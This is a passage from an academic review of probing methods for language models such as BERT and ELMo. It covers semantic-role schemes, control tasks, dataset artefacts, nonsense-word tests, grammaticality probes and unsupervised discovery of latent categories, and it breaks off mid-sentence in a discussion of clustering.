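The first three German verbs belong to a frame for expressing a judgement. The conversion mapped this frame's Communicator to Arg0 and its Evaluee, the thing judged, to Arg3. The decision, the criticism's content and the cancellation are therefore all labelled Arg3. "Defended" belongs to another frame, in which the direct object became Arg1. Under the usual PropBank convention, we would expect most of these objects to be Arg1. To distinguish Arg1 from Arg3 in the German data, a probe needs information about the verb's frame, which the labels don't include.

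The accuracies fit this account, since labels that depend on a hidden frame would be harder to predict. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the low German scores to the small training set, but its size cannot easily explain a drop from 0.96 to 0.71. When Kuznetsov later trained the English probes on fewer sentences, PropBank accuracy levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, and the German corpus has 2,800. However, multilingual BERT may also represent German less well.

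This is still an explanation after the fact. A direct test would be to convert the English FrameNet labels into numbers in the same way and train a new probe on them. If the conversion is responsible, the weights for English predicates should look like FrameNet's even though the labels look like PropBank's. Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that probing studies always specify the scheme and its implementation, and the German case shows why naming the scheme alone is not enough.

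### Probing for graded properties

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained a separate linear regression for each of the 11 properties in Reisinger and colleagues' data, which supplied 9,700 arguments. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe accounts for.

| Agent-like property | $R^2$ | Patient-like property | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | 0.83 | Stationary | 0.39 |
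| Aware of the event | 0.78 | Changes state | 0.37 |
| Chooses to be involved | 0.75 | Changes possession | 0.26 |
| Causes the event | 0.68 | Created | 0.22 |
| Exists as a physical object | 0.63 | Destroyed | 0.11 |
| Changes location | 0.49 | | |

An untrained copy of BERT scored 0.21 for the property of causing the event and 0.11 or less for every other property. An earlier study had trained one probe on all the properties together and found the information spread evenly over the layers. With separate probes, some properties had a clear pattern in the weights for the argument, similar to the pattern for dependency relations. Most of these properties were agent-like, and most were associated with being the subject. The weights for the predicate had no clear pattern.

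The high score for sentience may have little to do with semantic roles. Annotators were asked whether the participant was sentient, with no reference to the verb, so the noun alone often determines the answer. "Mary" is sentient whether she buys a car or somebody sees her. Whether the participant chose to be involved is a better test, because it depends on the event as well as the participant, but a probe could still do fairly well by recognising people. A baseline with static word embeddings would have measured how well the words alone predict these labels, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych did not include one.

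### How far to trust the layer weights

The three categorical schemes differ in number of labels as well as in principles. A probe choosing among 189 roles might need more information about the verb than one choosing among five, whatever the roles mean. The German data are some evidence against such an effect, because PropBank with ten labels and FrameNet with 300 had almost the same centre for predicates. In English, VerbNet's centre was close to FrameNet's, although VerbNet has about an eighth as many labels.

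The German results could be similar simply because the weights are nearly equal across layers, and such weights look alike under any scheme. With BERT's 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11, equal weights give a centre of 5.5, and the German centres are not far from that. Kuznetsov's experiment with smaller English training sets confirmed that less data makes the weights more even, and the rough pattern for each task appeared after 500 to 1,000 sentences. The German weights differ between predicates and arguments, so they are not completely flat, but differences of a few tenths of a layer deserve little confidence.

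Kuznetsov also trained probes on four English UD treebanks, which contain different kinds of text but follow the same scheme. The weights for parts of speech and dependency relations were similar in all four. This makes it less likely that the differences between the role schemes are accidents of training, though he did not run the same test on roles. He notes in the thesis that the weights for dependency relations look much the same under different dependency schemes, whereas the structural probe of Kulmizev and colleagues did separate UD from SUD. One method can thus miss a difference between schemes that another detects.

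Layer weights are indirect evidence. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that training sets them without reference to new sentences, so they do not show which layers matter for unseen data. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) add in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that a layer's contribution depends on its weight multiplied by its vectors, so a layer with vectors half as long needs twice the weight to contribute as much. In XLNet, a model related to BERT, the vectors that enter the first layer are far shorter than the rest, and a large weight on them may only compensate for their length. BERT's vectors are fairly similar in length across layers, so the problem is less serious for Kuznetsov and Gurevych, but Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect the conclusions.

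The weights may also vary too little to be informative. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) learned them for 247 tasks on word forms and grammar. In multilingual BERT, no task's largest weight was more than 2.22 times its smallest. Those probes had an extra hidden layer and different labels, so the weights in the role probes could well have varied more. Still, a centre of gravity doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if the probe lost the layer with the largest weight.

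Fayyaz and colleagues prefer to probe each layer separately and measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. The probe has to predict each new portion of the data after training only on the earlier portions, so a layer that makes the labels easier to learn needs fewer bits. For semantic roles, one could test the main result directly by keeping the argument's layer fixed, varying only the predicate's, and finding which predicate layer gives the lowest bit count under each scheme.

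### Roles in newer models

No later study appears to have repeated the three-scheme comparison on a recent model. Work from 2026 defines roles in other ways. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, replaced role labels with questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. The probe is in effect given the role and has to find the participant in the sentence.

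Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models, with between 0.4 and 57 million parameters apart from the word embeddings, to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They tested the models on answers to questions, scoring the overlap between predicted and correct answers. In the largest model, a probe on the frozen layers scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for untrained layers and 65.8 when the whole model was trained on the task. The frozen layers clearly contributed something, although the probe could still adjust the word embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi chose questions because these need no explicit annotation scheme, but somebody still has to decide which questions to ask. They also went back to role names such as "Agent" and "Location" when they described individual neurons.

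*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided human annotation by generating text from known relations. One task used sentences such as "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The farmer is helped by the teacher". The probe had to recover who was related to whom from the distances between vectors, and the kind of relation from their directions. It worked best around layers 12 to 15 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scored close to zero on an untrained copy. It recovered the kind of relation less than half as well when the text mentioned two more people.

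Using generated text avoids annotators' errors, but researchers still have to choose a role scheme. Diego-Simón and colleagues gave "follows" and "helps" separate directions, so their probe learned something closer to FrameNet's roles than to a general Agent. A probe trained to find a single direction for all agents might work best at different layers, as the PropBank probe did for English verbs.

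## Tests of whether probe scores come from the dataset or the model

A probe on an untrained copy of BERT can still get many labels right by memorising the label each word usually has. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", whose vector a probe may learn to tag as a verb without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence.

Probes can also exploit other shortcuts in the labelled data. The test set may repeat items from the training set, the meanings of two words may suggest that they belong together, and a word's neighbours may reveal its label. Researchers have tested for all three. Most of these tests measure how much the probe learned by itself, and only a few address the circular argument that a probe's accuracy supports the labelling scheme.

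### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on meaningless labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the real task's tag set, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. The language model cannot have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to learn them from the labelled examples. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

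Take the sentences "The dogs bark" and "The bark echoed", with control labels drawn at random:

| | The | dogs | bark | The | bark | echoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun | verb |
| Control label | noun | verb | noun | noun | noun | determiner |

A probe that had only memorised one label per word would get all six control labels right but only five of the six real tags, because "bark" has two different tags. Its selectivity would be 83 − 100 = −17 points. A probe that got all six real tags right but only two control labels would have a selectivity of 100 − 33 = 67 points.

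Hewitt and Liang used ELMo representations and the Penn Treebank's 45 tags. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, an extra stage of computation between the vector and the label.

| Probe and representation | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
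| 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so it mostly uses its extra capacity to memorise labels. Even the linear probe learns 71 per cent of the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units helped limit memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe but did not reliably help.

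Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. But words are easier to memorise from the untrained network, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second-layer probe relies less on word identity. Their inference is reasonable, though the second layer's score of 65 per cent on the control task means that a good deal of word identity is still available in that layer.

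Hewitt and Liang also found that the probe with 1,000 hidden units often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank labels it singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of being plural and being a name. But "Systems" is plural in form, so the probe was also marked wrong for departing from an annotation convention.

The control task for dependency links gave each word an arbitrary rule: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy on the real links and 93.0 per cent on the arbitrary ones.

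Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task doesn't resemble language. A control task gives a word the same tag every time, whereas "love" in a real corpus is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal system for the control task memorises words and guesses the most frequent tag for new ones. A control score therefore measures how well a probe memorises, which may not be what helps it predict the real labels.

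*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompting method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it looked like the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. It can help because the labels depend on word identity, which the representation encodes.

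Control tasks remain in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies them to labels from UD's English Web Treebank (EWT), among others. Researchers have also adapted them to detect other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore gave all the states at one position the same random label. It also shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat this second control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, omits control tasks on the grounds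 that its probes are not at risk of memorising a label for each word.

Control tasks assess the strength of the probe. They use the same label set as the real task, so they cannot test whether those labels suit the model. For example, a probe could be highly selective, and equally so, whether prepositions and subordinating conjunctions share one tag, as in the Penn Treebank, or have separate tags, as in Universal Dependencies.

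### Repeated items in the test sets

An annotation artefact is a regularity in a labelled dataset that lets a classifier guess the label without using the property being tested. For example, in one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, a negation is a strong hint that the label is "contradiction". *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) looked for such artefacts in 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks.

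The main cue was repetition between the training and test data. If "Google" occurs in the training data only as an organisation, a probe can label it correctly in the test data by memorising that label. Another test measured how often a guess based on an item's label frequencies in the training data would be right. In one coreference dataset, 78 per cent of the test pairs had the answer "not coreferent".

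They then removed the test items that exact memory would solve and compared trained with untrained copies of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. The table gives some results for linear probes on BERT, in per cent. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the relative drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task and dataset | Items solved by memory | Trained, all items | Untrained, all items | Trained, remaining items | Untrained, remaining items |
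|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 97 | 97 | 66 | 83 | 25 |
| Names, CoNLL-2003 | 87 | 97 | 83 | 88 | 54 |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 62 | 87 | 53 | 79 | 34 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32 | 73 | 51 | 68 | 44 |
| Dependency links, Penn Treebank | 68 | 69 | 66 | 64 | 63 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the memorisable items hurt the untrained model more than the trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report relative drops, which look larger for a model that starts from a lower score. They conclude that probes on untrained models depend heavily on memory, and that the trained models' advantage becomes clear once the repeated items are gone. The trained model's lead grows from 31 points to 59 for parts of speech and from 14 to 34 for names, but barely changes for semantic roles, from 22 to 23.

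In four of the other six datasets, few test items could be solved from memory, so filtering changed little. In the remaining two, the task is to predict whether a dependency link exists between two words. The linear probe does almost equally badly on trained and untrained BERT in this task, but the probe's design may be the reason. It receives the average of the two words' vectors, so it can only add up evidence from each word separately. A probe with a hidden layer scores 87 on the filtered Penn Treebank items with trained BERT and 80 with untrained BERT.

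The figure of 97 per cent for parts of speech is puzzling because, by Ray Choudhury and Kalra's definition, it should count only words that had a single tag in the training data, and common English words such as "that" and "have" take several. They may instead have counted any word that appeared in training with the same tag. In either case, the filter leaves only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test words, and many of these must be rare or new to the probe. An untrained network gives the probe almost no information about a new word's tag. Most such words appeared in the raw text BERT was trained on, so it may have learned that they behave like nouns or verbs. Static word embeddings would have the same advantage, so the study needed them as a further baseline to show that the gap comes from BERT's handling of context.

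These results also bear on a dispute about how to score probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed scoring probes by bit count, partly because trained and untrained models often gave similar accuracies. Fayyaz and colleagues later preferred this method. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that, after filtering, ordinary accuracy separates trained from untrained models well enough, at least on large datasets. They do not intend this as a general criticism of scoring by bit count.

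Most of the repetition comes from the language rather than the annotators, since "the" is a determiner nearly everywhere in English. Removing repeated items makes the test harder but doesn't change the annotation scheme, so "from" still depends on "room" in a filtered UD treebank. The SUD version of the same treebank has the same words and would get the same result on a check for repeated words. A dataset can therefore be free of artefacts and still rest on an analysis that many linguists reject.

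### How much neighbouring words could explain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) had already given a reason to doubt this in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. A probe trained on one word's vector may also be using information about the surrounding words, because the model has mixed that information into the vector.

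To measure how much information a word's BERT vector contains about the surrounding words, researchers trained probes to identify the word's neighbours from that vector. The probes chose from a vocabulary of 8,282 words.

| Word to identify | Best accuracy (%) | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 5 |

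At layer 0, before BERT adds any context, the accuracies were between 6 and 12 per cent. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard the results as conservative because predicting the wrong form of the right word counts as an error, even though that form would be almost as useful for predicting a label.

They therefore proposed the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. If the vector for "bark" encodes that the previous word is "the", a probe could learn from the treebank that words after "the" are often nouns, even if the model has no category of noun. This bears on the circularity worry, because the categories would then come from the training labels. It would be unsurprising for the probe to learn UD's categories from UD labels and SUD's from SUD labels.

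Control tasks cannot rule out the hypothesis that a probe relies on information about neighbouring words. A control label depends only on the word itself, so its neighbours do not help predict it. A probe that relied on neighbours could therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control, and so appear highly selective. Static embeddings are no better as a baseline because they contain no context. An untrained network does mix in context, but perhaps in a form that is harder for a probe to extract.

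Kunz and Kuhlmann also questioned the idea that a weak probe can find only what the model has already computed. If that were so, the advantage of BERT's higher layers over layer 0 should be greatest when the probe has few training examples. But with up to 1,024 examples for dependency labels, or 512 for dependency links, the probe did better on layer 0 than on layer 6. The probe seems to learn easy cases first, such as the link between "the" and its noun, which it can predict from the word alone.

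The hypothesis offers another explanation for the order in which properties appear across BERT's layers, one that doesn't require the model to know grammar. Probes recover parts of speech most easily from low layers, where information about a word's immediate neighbours is clearest, and sentence structure from middle layers, where information about more distant words is clearest.

However, the hypothesis is very hard to refute. Any fact about a sentence's grammar depends on its words, so a sufficiently powerful probe could always have worked it out from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that a decisive baseline probably cannot exist until researchers fully understand the model. The hypothesis is also more convincing for parts of speech than for long grammatical links. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is six words from "was", and information about a word's identity is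 already much weaker three words away. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes become less accurate as links get longer, which fits the hypothesis but would also happen if models represented long links less well.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe could also use word meanings as a shortcut, linking "dog" to "barked" because dogs bark, without any information about sentence structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the EWT test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form, where one was available. "The dog has chased the cat from the room" might become "The blick has dorfed the plisk from the snabe". The function words, endings and gold tree stay the same.

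They trained the structural probe and the simple parser that an earlier study had compared with it, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They trained both probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both kinds of sentence. If the probes relied on syntax alone, their scores should have been the same on both.

All the scores fell, with the share of links the parser recovered dropping by 15.4 percentage points on average. With BERT, the parser still beat a baseline of static embeddings plus word positions by 20.4 points. On the structural probe's distance correlation, BERT's lead over a baseline that predicts the most typical tree for each sentence length shrank by 53 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77 per cent. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from a baseline that joins each word to the next.

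Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences and may have learned to rely on meaning because it was available there. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but the researchers did not have enough invented words to do this. The models had also never seen the invented words, so their vectors for these words may be poor for reasons unrelated to syntax.

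The gold trees cause a further problem because they keep attachment decisions that may have depended on meaning. In the original sentence, an annotator can use meaning to decide whether "from the room" belongs with "chased" or "the cat", but in the nonsense version nobody can tell whether "from the snabe" belongs with "dorfed" or "the plisk". Even a probe that captured English syntax perfectly would lose marks on such phrases, so part of the drop was unavoidable. Scoring only the links that people could agree on from the nonsense sentence alone would help.

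The baselines did well partly because the task is easier than it looks. Five words can form only $5^{3} = 125$ different trees if links have no direction or label, and some of these trees are far more common than others. Adding directions and 36 possible labels raises that number to just over a billion.

The test thus separates syntax from meaning within UD but cannot test UD itself. A probe that passed could recover UD's links without help from familiar words, but a probe might also pass if someone converted the nonsense sentences to SUD and repeated the experiment.

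### Comparing probe scores with grammatical judgements

Testing the annotation scheme requires evidence from outside the treebank. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* used BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If models rely on something like UD trees to do this, models from which probes can recover those trees more accurately should pass more often.

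The study covered 32 models with up to eight billion parameters and three syntax probes, including the structural probe. An automatic UD parser produced the trees. For each probe, the researchers fitted a line predicting a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score. Structural probe scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. Scores from a probe that predicts each word's head accounted for none of it.

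Of BLiMP's 13 types of phenomenon, only anaphor agreement ("The cats licked themselves" against "The cats licked itself") gave a significant result, and only for two of the probes. The researchers also trained a control probe unrelated to syntax, which predicts how similar two words of the same class are in an older set of static embeddings. Its scores accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation on irregular word forms, so an occasional correlation is weak evidence that a model relies on the probed structure.

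The annotation scheme also limited which sentences the researchers could use, regardless of what the models encoded. For subject-verb agreement, they checked whether the probe recovered the link between the subject and the verb that agrees with it. In "the plays have alarmed", the agreeing verb is "have", but UD attaches "plays" to "alarmed". They had to discard every pair of this kind, which left 236 of 1,000 pairs in one set and 345 in another. SUD attaches the subject to the auxiliary, so they could have kept many of these pairs if they had used it.

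This experiment bears on circularity because BLiMP's judgements do not come from the treebank and could have supported the claim that models use UD-like trees. They did not, but the result doesn't refute UD either. The models' BLiMP scores were fairly close together, which leaves less variation to explain. A model might also pass BLiMP by using a different kind of tree, or no tree at all. Repeating the study with SUD trees would help distinguish these possibilities.

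Another approach is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat the majority baseline. Removing 12 coarse part-of-speech categories reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94 to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90. Removing information about where phrases begin caused no such drop, although a probe had recovered it with 85 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 59. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

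Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses something related to the labels. It cannot show that the labels have the right boundaries, because the labels determine what information gets deleted. If the model used finer word classes than the annotators did, deleting information about the 12 coarse classes would probably still make its predictions worse.

### Probes for grammaticality

Researchers can also avoid tree annotation by probing for grammaticality. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made their training labels with a program that damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and old books. It inserted up to five random words, deleted up to five, or shuffled five consecutive words. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" For each of six models with one to nine billion parameters,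 a linear probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the last token's vector.

The labels are only roughly right, because a damaged sentence can still be grammatical. In a sample, a language model classified about 6 per cent of the damaged sentences as grammatical and about 6 per cent of the originals as ungrammatical.

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or collected. They compared the probe's score for each sentence with the model's length-adjusted probability for it. The measure below is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B and are approximate where the paper gives a range.

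| Test set | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| CoLA (sentences from linguistics publications) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The probe never saw the test sets in training, so it could not have got these results by learning their quirks. The errors in the test sets also differ from those in training, since shuffling words at random would not produce "The cats licked itself". However, the probe did not always outperform sentence probability. On matched pairs testing ellipsis, it chose correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for sentence probability.

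The probe might instead detect sentences that are odd in any way. To check this, Wang and colleagues used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was worse than sentence probability at telling these pairs apart, and its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with sentence probability. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. On Swedish, the probe for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability.

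Wang and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training probes on BLiMP and testing them on the damaged sentences. The probes scored at least 0.97 for all six models. This is less impressive than the transfer in the other direction, because a sentence with random words inserted is easy to spot, but it does show that a probe trained on carefully matched pairs learns something that applies beyond them.

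*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* tested transfer between grammatical phenomena and took more precautions against the probe being too strong. Its probe uses the difference between the average vectors of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as its direction. The probe has nothing else to adjust, so it has little room to memorise. The study compared every probe with others trained on shuffled labels and counted a success only if the real probe was significantly better and at least 5 per cent ahead.

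As a further check, the study probed the word just before the error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes there scored within a few per cent of chance. The check is trivial for this sentence and its correct version, because both begin with the same words and the models process text from left to right. It is informative only for pairs that already differ before the error, where a probe could have picked up an irrelevant difference in wording.

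These grammaticality probes avoid much of the circularity because their labels do not depend on a particular kind of syntax tree. A linguist who prefers UD and one who prefers SUD can agree that "The cats licked itself" is ungrammatical. For the same reason, the probes cannot show which analysis of the sentence, if either, the model uses.

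## Studies that look for categories without detailed labels

Researchers have used two methods to look for categories in a model's vectors without detailed labels. In latent subclass learning, they train a probe on a yes/no question and let it sort the "yes" cases into unnamed groups. In concept clustering, they group the vectors by similarity, without any labels, and then ask people what the members of each group have in common. Both methods have found groupings that standard annotation schemes lack. Both also depend on human choices, including the question or words researchers start with and the names they give the groups.

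### Training a probe on a yes/no question

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, used questions such as whether a phrase is a named entity. Their training labels marked "Pierre Vinken" as an entity but did not say that he is a person. Ordinary logistic regression would give the phrase a single score and turn it into a probability:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

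Here $x$ is the phrase's vector and $w$ contains the learned weights. Michael and colleagues replaced the single score with $N = 32$ scores, one for each unnamed subclass:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right) = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}.$$

The probability depends only on the sum $S$. One high score is enough for a "yes", and the training label doesn't indicate which score should be high.

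Suppose there are only three subclasses, and "Pierre Vinken" gets the scores 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. Their sum, $S$, is 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/9.76, or about 0.90. Dividing each exponential by $S$ gives the subclasses' shares of the phrase, which are 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the phrase belongs to the first subclass. Because the correct answer is "yes", training raises all three scores in proportion to these shares, so the first rises most. Other names with similar vectors will tend to join the same subclass, which may in effect become a category of persons.

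The probe could also put every entity into one subclass, since that would be enough to answer the question. Michael and colleagues discouraged this with two extra terms in the training loss. If $C(x)$ is the distribution of shares for a phrase, the terms are

$$L_{\text{batch}} = \log N - \mathrm{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, C(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{phrase}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{H}\big(C(x)\big).$$

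The batch term averages the shares over many phrases and then takes the entropy. It is zero when the phrases as a whole use all 32 subclasses equally. The phrase term takes the entropy for each phrase and then averages, so it is zero when every phrase belongs entirely to one subclass. In the example, the shares have an entropy of 0.76 bits, which the phrase term would push towards zero. When weighted equally, the two terms together reward the probe for making the subclass as informative as possible about the phrase.

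The results for named entities in BERT-large show why both terms are necessary:

| Extra terms | Effective number of subclasses | Effective number per phrase | Match with gold types (F1) | Accuracy on the yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Batch term only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Phrase term only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

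The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, so rare subclasses add less to it than common ones. With the batch term alone, the probe spread each phrase over nearly all the subclasses, and with the phrase term alone, it put every phrase in the same subclass. With both terms, it came closer to the gold types, which have an effective number of 9.71, but was less accurate on the original question.

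The F1 score here is B-cubed, a standard score for clusters. For each phrase, precision is the share of its subclass that has the same gold type, and recall is the share of its gold type that falls in the same subclass. The probe never trained on the gold types, but Michael and colleagues used this score to choose the weights of the two terms, which favoured groupings that resemble the gold types. This makes a match slightly less impressive.

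### What ELMo and BERT grouped together

In their main experiments, Michael and colleagues used the edge-probing design with a small hidden layer. They trained five probes for each task and kept the one that agreed most with the other four. The table gives the B-cubed F1 for some entity types.

| Entity type | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Percentage | 0.28 | 0.60 |
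| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Law | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's vectors produced a clear category of persons, while BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities but produced a clearer category of dates. This may be partly because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into fragments. Given only the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, before any context is added, the same probe found groups almost unrelated to the gold types.

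Michael and colleagues suggest that laws, events and languages scored badly because distinguishing them takes specialised knowledge of the world. The score is also biased against rare types. The effective number of subclasses is about seven, so a rare type will probably share a subclass with a more common type, and its precision will then be very low whatever the model encodes.

The most striking result is that, in both models, the probe grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with ordinals and kept larger cardinals apart, even though the gold types separate cardinals from ordinals. This resembles the earlier example with invented number words.

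Michael and colleagues saw this grouping in a plot of the subclass scores. Their F1 scores cannot measure it because the gold types do not record size. The models may not be grouping by size. English newspapers usually spell out small numbers and most ordinals, as in "three" and "third", but write larger numbers in digits, so the probe could have separated words from digits. However, that boundary would more naturally fall at nine or ten than at seven. Checking whether "three" and "3" land in the same subclass would help show which explanation is right.

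The probe's subclasses for semantic roles also differed from the gold labels, which came from PropBank. Those labels have an effective number of 8.7, but the probe used 18.7 subclasses for BERT and 22.4 for ELMo. In BERT, Arg0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of only 0.17, and Arg1 had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09. The probe had split each of these core roles into several subclasses, which makes sense because PropBank's numbered roles cover participants that VerbNet and FrameNet distinguish.

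The splitting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the batch term rewards the probe for using many subclasses. On coreference, where every "yes" pair has the same gold label, the probe still used an effective 15.6 subclasses for BERT. The term does not force the probe to use many, since on relations such as "founded by" it used only 3.9, although the gold labels have 24.8. But Michael and colleagues do not describe what the finer role subclasses contain, so these might be finer roles or the same role at different distances from the verb. The broader pattern partly follows position, as Arg0 usually comes just before the verb and Arg1 just after it.

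### Strong positives and weak negatives

Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power, meaning that it rarely indicates a category that the representation lacks but often misses one that is there.

The first half of this claim addresses the worry that supervised probes may learn categories from their training labels. A supervised probe on BERT reached an F1 of 0.87 for entity types, but it was trained on labels for those types. The ELMo probe was trained only on the labels "entity" and "not an entity", so it is unlikely to have grouped the persons together unless their vectors already had something in common. The gold type labels then provide an independent check on the groups. Dunn and Eida had no such check for the clusters they found within a clause type.

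Groupings can be checked against gold labels only for categories that somebody has already annotated. A new grouping, such as one that puts small numbers together with ordinals, cannot be checked this way. The evidence is therefore weakest for the discoveries that a supervised probe could not have made.

A probe's failure to find a category is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. BERT may have the information needed to recognise persons despite its score of 0.48 for them. The probe may have grouped persons with countries because that was enough to answer the yes/no question. Michael and colleagues list other factors that could change the groups, including how the model splits words, what it was trained on and how the probe is built. They also chose the smallest hidden layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the yes/no question, which was sometimes too small for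 a supervised probe to do its best on the detailed labels.

The answer to the yes/no question can depend on a linguistic theory. To study dependencies, Michael and colleagues asked whether two words are linked in a UD treebank. In the sentence about the dog, "room" and "chased" would be a "yes" pair under UD but not under SUD. The probe could sort links into its own types, but UD determined which words were linked.

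Even a small change to the task can affect how many subclasses the probe finds. When the task ignored the direction of the links, the effective number of subclasses for BERT rose from 11.2 to 18.5. The choice of negative examples may matter too. For entities, these were random noun phrases, so the probe only had to distinguish names and dates from ordinary noun phrases.

### Clustering BERT's vectors without a task

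In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) objected that a supervised task influences which categories a method finds. They instead clustered the vectors from BERT's final layer without a supervised task.

They took 250,000 sentences of news, containing about five million tokens, and kept about 210,000 tokens. Each token began as a cluster of its own. At every step, the algorithm merged the two clusters whose union would add least to the total variance within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with average vectors $m_A$ and $m_B$, the added variance is

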